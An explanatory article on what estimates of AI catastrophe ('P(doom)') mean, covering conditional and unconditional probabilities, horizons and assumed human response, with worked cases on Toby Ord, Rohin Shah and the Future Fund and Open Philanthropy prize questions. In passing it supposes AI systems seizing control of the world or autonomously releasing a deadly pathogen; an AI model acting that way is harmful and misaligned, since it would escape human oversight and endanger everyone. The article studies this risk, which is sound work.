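# Conditional and unconditional probabilities of AI catastrophe

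## What an AI catastrophe probability has to specify

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate, usually given as a percentage, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster for humanity as a whole. Researchers, company heads and forecasters give these estimates in surveys, books and interviews, often calling them "P(doom)", a nickname that spread from online forums to newspapers in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes P(doom) as a subjective probability and notes that people count different scenarios as doom and have no standard method for estimating it.

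Suppose a speaker says there is "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe". One listener takes this to mean a one-in-ten chance that everyone is dead by 2030. Another takes it to mean that AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work), if anyone ever builds it, has a one-in-ten chance of seizing power at some later time. The speaker may have meant neither. The number has no definite meaning until the speaker fixes five things:

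1. The event: what has to happen. Example: "everyone on Earth dies because of what AI systems do."
2. The horizon: the date or period within which the event must happen to count. Example: "by the end of 2100."
3. The condition: what the estimate takes for granted. Example: "if someone builds AGI by 2070."
4. The intervention assumption: how much the estimate supposes people will do to reduce the risk. Example: "with no safety effort beyond what is already under way."
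5. The kind of figure: the output of a model, or a person's overall belief. Example: "my three estimates multiply to 10%, though I believe the real chance is nearer 15%."

Most published figures leave at least one of these unspecified. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists some of the things people mean by the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after AGI, or superintelligence, arrives, given that it does. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published existential risk estimates, warns that it is often hard to tell precisely what someone was estimating or which conditions they had in mind, and that most of the estimates he
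 groups under one heading are not of exactly the same thing.

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, requires a question to be defined well enough that someone could determine the true answer, at least in principle. "Will AI turn out catastrophically?" does not meet this requirement. "Will at least 10% of people alive in 2030 die within five years because of AI systems?" comes much closer, although two honest judges could still disagree about which deaths were "because of" AI systems.

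### Belief in something that can happen at most once

Anyone can check a forecaster's "30% chance of rain" by collecting the days on which she said 30% and counting how many were wet. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, call this the frequentist notion of probability, in which the number reflects how often something has happened. Human extinction has no such record, and nobody would survive to read one. They quote Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Lesser disasters help only partly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe ones have never happened, so past data cannot supply their frequency.

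People who give a probability of AI catastrophe are reporting a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. One old way to define a credence uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out a version in which a person has a credence of 10% in an event if 10 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens. The encyclopedia measures the prize in utility, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Betting on the end of the world is impractical because a winner couldn't collect. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price the person considers fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

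Two people can hold different credences in the same event without either having miscounted, because there is nothing to count. But each person's credences still have to follow the rules of probability. Someone whose credences break these rules would accept a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out, which philosophers call a Dutch book. The same rules make it possible to convert one kind of figure into another.

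### Events that go by the same name

"Catastrophe" in the broad sense means mass death above a stated threshold, often 10% of humanity. Extinction means the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen even if people survive. Extinction entails both of the others, so a consistent forecaster's probability of extinction cannot exceed their probability of either one over the same period. Catastrophe and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other, so either can be the more probable. For example, a disaster that kills 15% of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild is a catastrophe but not an existential one. If humanity permanently loses any say over its future in a stable world where nobody dies early, that is an existential catastrophe without the mass death that the broad sense requires.

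AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, overlaps with all of these, since it might kill everyone or no one. A commenter in the forum discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says the biggest problem with the term is that it conflates takeover, extinction, extinction caused by takeover and the loss of all future value, to which he would give quite different probabilities. People also understand the word "doom" differently. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, another forum post, includes the reaction that it seems odd to call a civilisation doomed if everyone in it is flourishing, even if it has given up a larger future.

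### Conditional and unconditional figures

A conditional probability, written P(C | A), is the probability of C on the assumption that A is true. The usual definition divides the probability that both happen by the probability of A:

P(C | A) = P(C and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

An unconditional probability, P(C), makes no such assumption. It averages over every way the world might go.

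Let A stand for "someone builds AGI by date T" and C for "an AI catastrophe happens by T". Every future that contains the catastrophe either has AGI by T or lacks it, and none does both, so the probabilities of the two cases add up to P(C). Rewriting each case with the definition above gives the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

Suppose two people both think that if AGI arrives by T, the chance of catastrophe by T is 20%, and both treat the chance of an AI catastrophe without AGI as negligible. One gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by T, so her unconditional probability of catastrophe is 0.60 × 20%, or 12%. The other gives it a 95% chance, so his is 19%. These figures differ only because the two disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive by T, but a newspaper that printed them side by side would give the impression that he thinks AGI is more dangerous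 than she does.

Conversely, a third person might think AGI has only a 15% chance of arriving by T but would be catastrophic 80% of the time, and she too would report 12%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, objects to the term "p(doom)" partly because people with the same number "may have wildly different models" (*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*). Readers can't calculate a conditional probability from an unconditional one without knowing what probability its author gave to A.

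The second term of the formula, P(not A) × P(C | not A), is sometimes too large to leave out, and it matters most for people who doubt that AGI will come soon. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue that AI need not reach human level, or meet any definition of AGI, to threaten humanity's existence. If the first two people in the example both put the chance of catastrophe without AGI at 5%, including the second term raises her total from 12% to 14% and his from 19% to 19.25%.

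The probability also depends on whether C covers only AI catastrophes or catastrophes from any cause. If C includes nuclear wars and pandemics, the second term is no longer small for anyone who worries about them. Building AGI might even lower the total probability, because safe and capable AI could help prevent other disasters, as Critch and Krueger note.

### Horizons

A person's cumulative probability for a given event, estimated on a single day, cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. "Extinction by 2100" includes every case of "extinction by 2050", plus extinction in the years between. If someone gave 5% to extinction by 2050 and 3% to extinction by 2100, a bettor could sell them a $1 bet on the first for 5 cents and buy a $1 bet on the second from them for 3 cents. The bettor would gain at least 2 cents whatever happened, because the second bet pays out whenever the first does.

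How much the figure should rise depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. One commenter on King's post describes people who think that present methods will never produce AGI, but that AGI will be hard to align with human aims when it does come. They would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. If they gave a P(doom) with no date, a listener could not tell which figure they meant. King says the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills us.

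A conditional probability, however, can fall as the deadline moves later, because the condition often changes with the deadline. Consider another invented person, who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and who puts AI catastrophe at 12% by 2040 and 18% by 2100, with AGI as the only route to it. Her unconditional probability rises, as it must, but her probability of catastrophe given AGI by the same date falls from 30% (12/40) to 20% (18/90). These figures are consistent, since she may think that people would be better prepared for a later AGI. The deadline itself can also account for part of such a fall, because AGI that arrives in 2099 has only a year in which to cause a catastrophe that counts. A careful question therefore specifies one date by which AGI must arrive and, separately, how long afterwards a catastrophe still counts.

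### What people will do about it

Unlike the path of an asteroid that no one can deflect, the danger from AI depends on what people decide to build, how fast they build it and what precautions they take. Anyone who gives an unconditional probability of AI catastrophe is therefore also forecasting, knowingly or not, what people will do. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, add that the estimate can change the outcome, because people who overestimate the likelihood of a catastrophe will probably work harder to prevent it and so make it less likely.

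Beard and his co-authors generally assumed "business as usual" when interpreting the 67 published claims about different hazards that they reviewed. By this they meant that people go on reducing a risk about as much as they did when someone assessed it. They suspected that this assumption overstates most future risk because it leaves out new technical fixes and policies, although economic development can also make the world more fragile. The assumption is a sensible way to read a large and mixed literature, but it cannot establish what any one estimator had in mind.

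A business-as-usual figure is a conditional probability, even when the condition is unstated. In another invented example, someone gives a 30% chance to a strong international response and a 70% chance to no effort beyond the present one. They put the risk at 5% in the first case and 25% in the second. As with AGI, the law of total probability gives their unconditional figure, which is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 25%, or 19%. They could truthfully answer 5%, 19% or 25%, depending on the question.

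Yudkowsky's first objection in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* is that the useful quantity is "action-conditional doom", the risk given a particular course of action. A commenter on King's post similarly complains that a bare P(doom) encourages fatalism by treating the risk as a constant of nature. But when estimates are conditional, listeners forget the condition. The same discussion considers asking for the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". One participant objects that developers will have different techniques by then, and predicts that people will quote the answers as unconditional forecasts. A comment in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that even "the status quo" can mean either what we have now or what would happen if we stayed passive. The risk "given a treaty" may also differ from the risk if we brought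 a treaty about, because a world that signs one unprompted probably differs in other ways.

### Model outputs and overall beliefs

Some figures come out of a calculation. An author breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the result is not yet the probability of the catastrophe. It is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, and an argument can go wrong in its background theory, in the model built on that theory or in the arithmetic. With S for "the argument is sound", the law of total probability again supplies the missing part:

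P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose the chance that the report contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which suggested that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

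"Probing the Improbable" argues that allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong matters much less when its estimate is moderate, where the correction might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds when the argument is very probably sound. A chain of guesses about machines that do not exist yet deserves less trust than a calculation in physics, so the correction is larger. Suppose a hypothetical model gives 10%, and its author thinks it is 60% likely to be sound. If the author puts the risk at 30% should the model be wrong, the overall estimate is 18%; if the author puts it at 2%, the overall estimate is 6.8%. Allowing for error almost always raises a one-in-a-billion estimate and lowers one near certainty. It can move a moderate estimate in either direction, so a reader cannot infer the author's overall estimate from the model's output alone.

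An overall probability can also leave out other people's opinions. King distinguishes a person's "inside view" from their "ultimate" probability. The inside view, or independent impression, is what someone would believe from their own reasoning alone. The ultimate probability, or all-things-considered credence, also gives weight to what other informed people think. The two can be far apart for someone who knows that most of their colleagues disagree with them.

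## Toby Ord's one in ten by 2120

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord put the chance from any cause over the same period at 1 in 6.

The 1 in 10 is the largest entry in a table of Ord's best guesses, which he explained in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and an asteroid or comet impact 1 in a million. He called the figures subjective and did not expect the book's arguments to compel anyone to accept them. He published them because a phrase like "serious risk" would leave readers unsure whether he meant 1 in a million or far more.

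In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview named after his book, Ord described three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia they can never leave. Robert Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, introduced the table as the chance of human extinction. Later in that conversation Ord said, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He thought an AI that had gone badly wrong might keep people alive because they would be the most interesting thing within its reach, but it would use them for its own ends. His probability that unaligned AI kills everyone by 2120 is therefore at most 1 in 10, and presumably lower.

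Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that moment is the last chance to launch a deflection mission. If an AI system took irreversible control in 2119 and people died out in 2130, the catastrophe would fall within his hundred years even though the extinction came after they ended.

### The same belief as 10% or 20%

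Ord divided the 10% into two questions. Will humanity develop something more intelligent than itself in the next hundred years? If it does, will it lose its whole potential? His answer to the first was "about a 50% chance". On the second, he gave humanity "only an 80% chance" of surviving the transition in charge of its own future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing it. Let A stand for "people create something more intelligent than humanity this century" and C for "unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe":

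P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) = 50% × 20% = 10%

Ord estimates a 10% chance that AI ruins humanity's future this century, and a 20% chance that it does so if people build AI more intelligent than themselves. Quoting him as saying either 10% or 20% would be accurate. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists the two estimates in separate rows. The condition appears beside the 20%, but someone who looked only at the names and numbers could mistake them for conflicting estimates of the same risk.

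The equation leaves out the second term of the law of total probability, the chance of catastrophe from AI that never surpasses humanity. With an invented figure of 2% for that term, Ord's total would rise only from 10% to 12%. A larger uncertainty is which AI catastrophes he meant. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, points out that Ord does not specify in the book exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. If the 1 in 10 covers only a system seizing control, his probability for all AI catastrophes is higher.

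Ord said the 50% reflected his own knowledge of the field and matched surveys of AI experts and of the public, so it already gives weight to other people's opinions. The 20% is more a matter of judgement. He observed that the people trying to align AI with human values found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful, and he thought it hard to justify more than an 80% chance of success. He said someone who put the total risk at 2% would not be far from him, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can change an estimate by a factor of five.

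In the table's caption, Ord says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means about 3% to 30%. Aird was surprised that Ord did not allow for a larger error. The 3% to 30% range is wider than the gap between Ord's unconditional 10% and conditional 20%, but that gap comes from the 50% chance he gives to such AI being built, not from error in the estimates. If he raised the conditional risk to 30% and kept that chance at 50%, his unconditional risk would be 15%, still half as large.

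### The response he already counts on

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate". He expects people to take the risks more seriously as the technologies mature, so he lowered his estimates. If people carried on mostly ignoring the risks, his best guess for the century would be about 1 in 3, which he compared to Russian roulette with two bullets. He thinks we will probably remove one bullet, and could remove practically all the risk if we "really got our act together". Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, took business as usual to mean roughly continuing present efforts without adding much, rather than doing nothing, and Ord agreed.

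The 1 in 3, like the 1 in 6, covers all existential risks together. Doubling the 1 in 10 gives AI's risk under business as usual, 20%, only if the expected response halves every risk alike. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the 1 in 6 (about 16.7%), which leaves roughly 6.7 for everything else. If the response reduces only the risk from AI, the business-as-usual figure for AI is about 27% (33.3 minus 6.7). If it reduces only the other risks, the figure stays at 10%. Ord expects people to respond to both AI and engineered pandemics, so neither extreme is likely, but his totals are compatible with anything in between.

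Even if doubling gave the right answer, the resulting 20% would not be the 20% in his breakdown. This table shows the difference, on the assumptions that the response halves the AI risk and leaves the 50% chance of building such AI unchanged:

| What people do | Whether or not they build AI more intelligent than humanity | If they build it this century |
|---|---|---|
| Respond as Ord expects | 10% (Ord) | 20% (Ord) |
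| Carry on as usual | 20% (illustration) | 40% (illustration) |

Someone who saw the two 20% figures without their conditions could easily confuse them. The response might also change the chance that anyone builds the AI, and the bottom row would then need different numbers.

Ord gave several reasons for expecting people to respond to the risks. He thinks the power of AI and biotechnology will become impossible to ignore as they advance, and that near misses will probably alarm people. He also thinks the arguments can persuade almost anyone if they focus on the loss of everything people value, instead of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations.

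Ord does not expect the response to remove all the danger. Even clear evidence that a machine would cause a disaster might not stop everyone from switching it on. Countries built nuclear weapons even though they knew how destructive a war would be, because the threat of mutual destruction served their strategies. Ord also worries that the evidence about AI will stay uncertain, so that some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and the ones who think it small will go ahead.

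The Covid pandemic, which began as the book came out, was an early test of how people respond to a global threat. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord said that Covid had united people against a common danger for only a few months before opinion split along national and political lines. He found later spending on pandemic defences disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. This is some reason not to rely on near misses to prompt people to act. But Covid was never an existential threat, and people might react more strongly to a threat that was.

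### Rohin Shah's 10% without extra help

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave what looks like the same number in August 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) reports his guess that there was a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", even without additional intervention from current longtermists. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and many work on AI safety for that reason. Shah's guess leaves about a 10% chance of extinction by this route.

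If Shah and Ord were talking about the same event, and extra effort lowers the risk, then Shah is the more optimistic of the two, even though both say 10%. His figure would fall below 10% if he counted the extra effort, while Ord's already counts it and would rise above 10% without it. Someone could even give a higher number than 10% without extra effort and still expect a lower final risk than Ord does. For example, a person who gave 15% and thought that extra effort would halve the risk would expect a final risk of 7.5%.

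Shah's estimate already includes the safety work that developers do for their own reasons. He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and he expected AI researchers to fix the underlying problems instead of patching over them. He pointed to the large amount of research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating people unfairly. He also thought the institutions building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Ord's business-as-usual figure is conditional on the whole world adding little to its present efforts, whereas Shah excluded only one group's additional work.

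Shah's other answers show how much this matters. AI Impacts lists his unconditional 2020 estimate of 5% for existential risk from AI, and a 2021 estimate of 33% to 70% for human extinction if "literally no one" tries to address the problems. The estimates are from different years and cover somewhat different events, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of safety work. But quoting only the 5% would give a very different impression of his views than quoting only the 70%.

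Shah and Ord also estimated the probability of different events, which weakens the comparison. Shah's 10% covers only extinction caused by AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, while Ord's includes futures in which people survive under AI control. If half of Ord's AI catastrophes killed everyone, and the response he expects halved the risk, his estimate of extinction from AI would be 5% with the response and 10% without it, and the apparent difference in optimism would largely disappear. These proportions are invented, but without the real ones we can't tell how far apart their views were. Shah's estimate also had no stated end date, and it was his independent impression, before he allowed for other researchers' opinions.

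Early descriptions of the interview left out some of this detail. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported that Shah saw an "unusually large (90%) chance" of AI being "safe without additional intervention". That wording doesn't specify whose intervention Shah had set aside, and "safe" covers far more than avoiding extinction by one route.

### Can counting the response breed complacency?

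Someone who hears Ord's "1 in 6" may conclude that other people will deal with the problem. If enough people think so, the response he expected will not happen, and on his own estimates the risk will be closer to 1 in 3. A reassuring estimate might therefore increase the risk, which is the reverse of the effect Rowe and Beard described, where an overestimate can reduce a risk by making people work harder.

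In a simplified model, humanity either responds strongly and removes nearly all the risk, or carries on as usual and faces a 1 in 3 risk. Ord's 1 in 6 then implies an even chance of each. If complacency cut the chance of a strong response from 50% to 30%, the overall risk would rise from about 17% to 23%. Ord could not fix this by publishing 23%, because the higher number might alarm people into acting, which would make it wrong too. He acknowledged that it is difficult to make an estimate that depends on whether people follow the estimator's advice.

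He had two main reasons for including the response anyway. First, he said that a probability normally means someone's best guess of the chance that something happens, and he argued in the book that a business-as-usual figure would overstate that chance. Second, he found business as usual hard to define, since it could mean that efforts stay at today's level or that they keep growing along today's trend. If spending on AI safety has been doubling every two years, a forecaster has to choose between assuming the present budget and assuming continued doubling, which would make the budget 32 times larger after ten years.

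These are good reasons for publishing the unconditional figure, but not for publishing it alone. Someone deciding whether to work on a risk needs to know how much the work would reduce it, and neither a figure that includes humanity's response nor one that excludes it shows this by itself. Shah's estimate could also breed complacency, since "safe without additional intervention" sounds as though nobody else needs to work on the problem, even with a 10% chance of extinction remaining. Ord suggested in the interview that perhaps the headline figure should be 1 in 3, the difference between the risk under business as usual and the near-zero risk that humanity could reach if it tried hard enough. He did give both numbers, and a reader who sees them together has little reason to be complacent. One commenter on Aird's post wanted to go further by giving separate percentages for better and worse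 paths that society might take.

Even a small probability of extinction is cause for concern. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord pointed out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused.

### Revisions since 2020

In his 2024 talk, Ord kept his estimate of 1 in 10. He had rounded his estimates coarsely, mostly to powers of ten, and said that "none of them have moved that far". For AI he saw "lots of changes, but no clear direction for the overall risk". The leading systems were now language models, which had learned a lot about human values from human writing and were not inherently agents with their own goals. He found this partly reassuring, though he expected people to turn them into agents. Competition between the largest technology companies had made things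 worse, but governments had begun to take existential risk from AI seriously. Ord called the change over the previous 16 months "amazing".

Ord's 1 in 10 already allowed for people starting to take the danger seriously, so good news of this kind should lower it only where governments did more than he had expected. It could lower a business-as-usual figure from 2020 even less, because that figure is the risk if governments do not take such action. In the talk, Ord drew a related distinction between human action that changes a risk and new evidence about how large the risk was all along.

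By July 2026 Ord expected powerful AI considerably sooner than before. He told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval running from about three years away to more than a hundred. He defined transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific and technological progress. In 2020 he had given a 50% chance to AI more intelligent than humanity arriving within the century. He now gave the same chance to a comparably powerful technology arriving within about twelve years, so his probability for the full century must be higher than 50%. If his interval leaves a 10% chance at each end, that probability is somewhat below 90%. Multiplying this range by the old 20% would give a risk of between 10% and 18%.

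That range is a calculation, not a revised estimate from Ord. The 20% came from a forecast in which AI might well arrive late in the century, after decades of preparation, and the risk could be greater if it arrives in the 2030s. In 2020 Ord told the Future of Life Institute that slowing technological progress would be extremely difficult and that he did not recommend trying. In 2026, however, he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence and thought an agreement between the United States and China more plausible than most people assumed. Such an agreement could make it less likely that anyone builds the AI, without making it safer if someone does.

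## The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy prize question: catastrophe given AGI by 2070

Ord gave his conditional 20% only when explaining how he had reached his 10%. Two prize contests included the condition in the question. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its probabilities. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) set out the rules. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Nick Beckstead, who had by then left the Fund, wrote that the Fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes.

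The first three rows of this table give each question word for word, in order. The other rows show whether the catastrophe had a deadline and what the organisers believed.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070," | "Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070, what is the probability that" |
| Event | "humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" | "humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe" |
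| Cause | "due to loss of control of AGI" | "due to loss of control over an AGI system?" |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | None | None |
| Probability of catastrophe, given the condition | 15% | About 5% to 50% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | About 10% to 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | Not asked |

The Future Fund's figures were Beckstead's own, and he warned that they did not necessarily represent the views of his team or its funders. He called them fair betting odds. Open Philanthropy's ranges show how much views differed within its judging panel.

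An entry that moved Beckstead's 15% estimate of the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 down to 7% or up to 35% would have won $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would have won $1.5 million. The Fund offered the same sums for changes to the 20% chance of AGI by 2043, with thresholds of 10% and 45% for the smaller prize and 3% and 75% for the larger. For AGI by 2100, it offered $500,000 for lowering the 60% chance to 30%, and nothing for raising it.

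### What counted as AGI and as catastrophe

Both questions concern loss of control, so they exclude catastrophes in which people deliberately use AGI to seize power. The Fund named that as a second great danger but gave no probability for it. The 15% is therefore lower than Beckstead's total probability of existential catastrophe from AGI, unless he thought the other kinds of catastrophe were negligibly likely.

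In reply to a question, Beckstead said he would call a future existentially catastrophic if it were excellent by today's standards but permanently achieved 1% or less of humanity's potential. Schukraft, who helped run the 2023 contest, called that classification debatable and told an entrant that it was fine to focus on extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Two people could agree on the probability of every possible future and still give different answers to the two questions if only one of them counted comfortable but limited futures.

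The definitions of AGI also differ. Open Philanthropy meant roughly AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Beckstead and colleagues counted any AI that transforms the world as profoundly as a computer program able to do any human's job for $25 an hour or less. They added that causing human extinction, or drastically limiting humanity's future, "automatically counts". When a commenter asked about borderline cases, Beckstead said he would probably count an AI that decided to release a deadly pathogen and did so without human direction, even if it could not yet run the economy. He would not count an AI that a person used to design a pathogen.

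This clause affects the second term of the law of total probability, which covers catastrophe without AGI. Under the Fund's definition, any AI system that escapes control and destroys humanity before 2070 counts as AGI, so the second term for that period is almost zero. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, a narrower system could destroy humanity without counting as AGI, and someone who thought this likely would have to add its probability separately.

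### Turning 15% into an unconditional figure

As with Ord's figures, multiplying the conditional risk by the chance of AGI gives the unconditional risk, which here is the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe. The chance used must be that of AGI by 2070, to match the date in the condition.

The Fund published probabilities of AGI by 2043 and by 2100, but not by 2070. Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the prizes, multiplied the published numbers to get "something like" a 3% risk before 2043 (20% × 15%) and 9% before 2100 (60% × 15%). Both products assume that the 15%, which is conditional on AGI by 2070, would be the same for AGI by 2043 or by 2100. Even if that is true, the 3% is the chance that AGI arrives before 2043 and leads to catastrophe at some point, possibly long after 2043.

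Beckstead gave enough detail to estimate the missing number. He described his forecast as a roughly trapezoidal curve from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail beyond. If the curve falls in a straight line and the probability of AGI by 2100 is 60%, the probability by 2043 is about 20%, which matches his published figure, and the probability by 2070 is about 41%. Multiplying that 41% by his 15% conditional probability of catastrophe gives an unconditional probability of about 6%. By the same conversion, the two $500,000 thresholds of 7% and 35% correspond to about 3% and 14%.

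The 6% includes catastrophes after 2070, because "by 2070" in both questions applies only to the development of AGI. If developers built AGI in 2068 and lost control of it in 2085, the resulting catastrophe would count. Reporting the converted figure as "a 6% risk of AI catastrophe by 2070" wrongly applies the deadline to the catastrophe. If, for illustration, a third of Beckstead's 6% came from catastrophes after 2070, his risk by that date would be 4%.

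The 6% also excludes the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. Beckstead put the chance of AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100 at about 19%. If AGI in those years carried a 5% risk, it would add about one percentage point, for a total of 7%. If it carried a 15% risk, the total would be the 9% that Rheingans-Yoo calculated.

The Open Philanthropy panel's estimates cannot be combined into an unconditional probability of catastrophe. Multiplying the lowest figures together (10% and 5%) and the highest (45% and 50%) gives a range from 0.5% to 22.5%. But one estimate is for AGI by 2043 and the other is conditional on AGI by 2070, and the judge who thought AGI least likely by 2043 may have been the one who thought it most dangerous. Averages of the two estimates would not help either, because the average of several people's products can differ from the product of their averages.

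### Why the date of AGI changes the risk

If AGI arrives by 2035, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it, and governments less time to agree on rules, than if it arrives in 2065. P(C | AGI by 2035) may therefore be higher than P(C | AGI by 2070), which is an average over all the years up to 2070, weighted by how likely AGI is to arrive in each.

In this invented example, Ana and Ben agree about how dangerous AGI would be at any given date, and both think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2070. They disagree only about when in that period it is likely to arrive.

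| When AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe if it arrives then | Ana's chance of arrival | Ben's chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2051 to 2070 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Any time by 2070 | | 50% | 50% |

Ana gives a 9.5% chance (6% + 3% + 0.5%) that AGI arrives by 2070 and catastrophe follows. Dividing by her 50% chance of AGI by 2070 gives her answer to the prize question, 19%. Ben gives a 5.25% chance (1.5% + 2.25% + 1.5%), and dividing by the same 50% gives his answer, 10.5%. A judge who compared their entries would think Ana considered AGI nearly twice as dangerous. If the question had said 2035 instead of 2070, both would have answered 30%.

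One commenter on the Fund's announcement wanted to remove this effect by asking about AGI "in 2070". Rheingans-Yoo preferred "by", because a funder needs to know about the years when AGI might arrive. He advised entrants to estimate the probability of AGI arriving in each year and the risk if it does, multiply the two, and add up the results. That sum is the joint probability, like Ana's 9.5%, so to answer the prize question an entrant would still have to divide it by the chance of AGI by 2070. The yearly estimates would also have given the figure for 2043 or any other date, and shown how much the answer depended on timing.

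Ana and Ben's 30% and 5% do not show how much humanity would gain by delaying AGI. Worlds in which AGI comes late differ from ours in other ways besides timing. In some of them, AGI is late because governments took the danger seriously and slowed development, and those governments would probably also insist on careful testing. A long recession might delay AGI just as much without making anyone more careful. Delay could even raise the risk, for example if computing power accumulated in the meantime and allowed a more sudden jump in ability once someone found the right method.

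Beckstead's AGI timelines already allowed for deliberate delay. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, asked whether they assumed no major slowdown from policy, conflict or developers' own caution. "No, they are unconditional," Beckstead replied. Reducing the result for a possible moratorium after converting the 15% to an unconditional probability would therefore count that possibility twice, because the 41% already includes it.

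### A prize that might change its own answer

Greg Colbourn, another commenter, quoted Michael Dickens's objection that the Future Fund's existence and the prize both lowered the risk. Rowe and Beard described this effect, in which a high estimate prompts people to lower the risk. The objection was reasonable because the Fund had said that better answers could change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars", though the grants would have mattered far more than the contest.

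A forecaster can allow for feedback of this kind. For example, imagine that the risk would be 30% if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing one lowers the risk by half the forecast, in percentage points. A published forecast of 30% would lower the risk to 15% and so be wrong, while a forecast of 20% would lower it to 20% and be right. In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will respond to a forecast. The Fund no longer existed by the end of November 2022, so anyone who had lowered their estimate that September because of its future grants would have had to raise it again.

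Another commenter, Emrik, pointed out that a cheap, working method of aligning AI would also have changed the judges' minds. An entrant could in principle have won the prize for a low probability by developing such a method, which would have reduced the risk itself.

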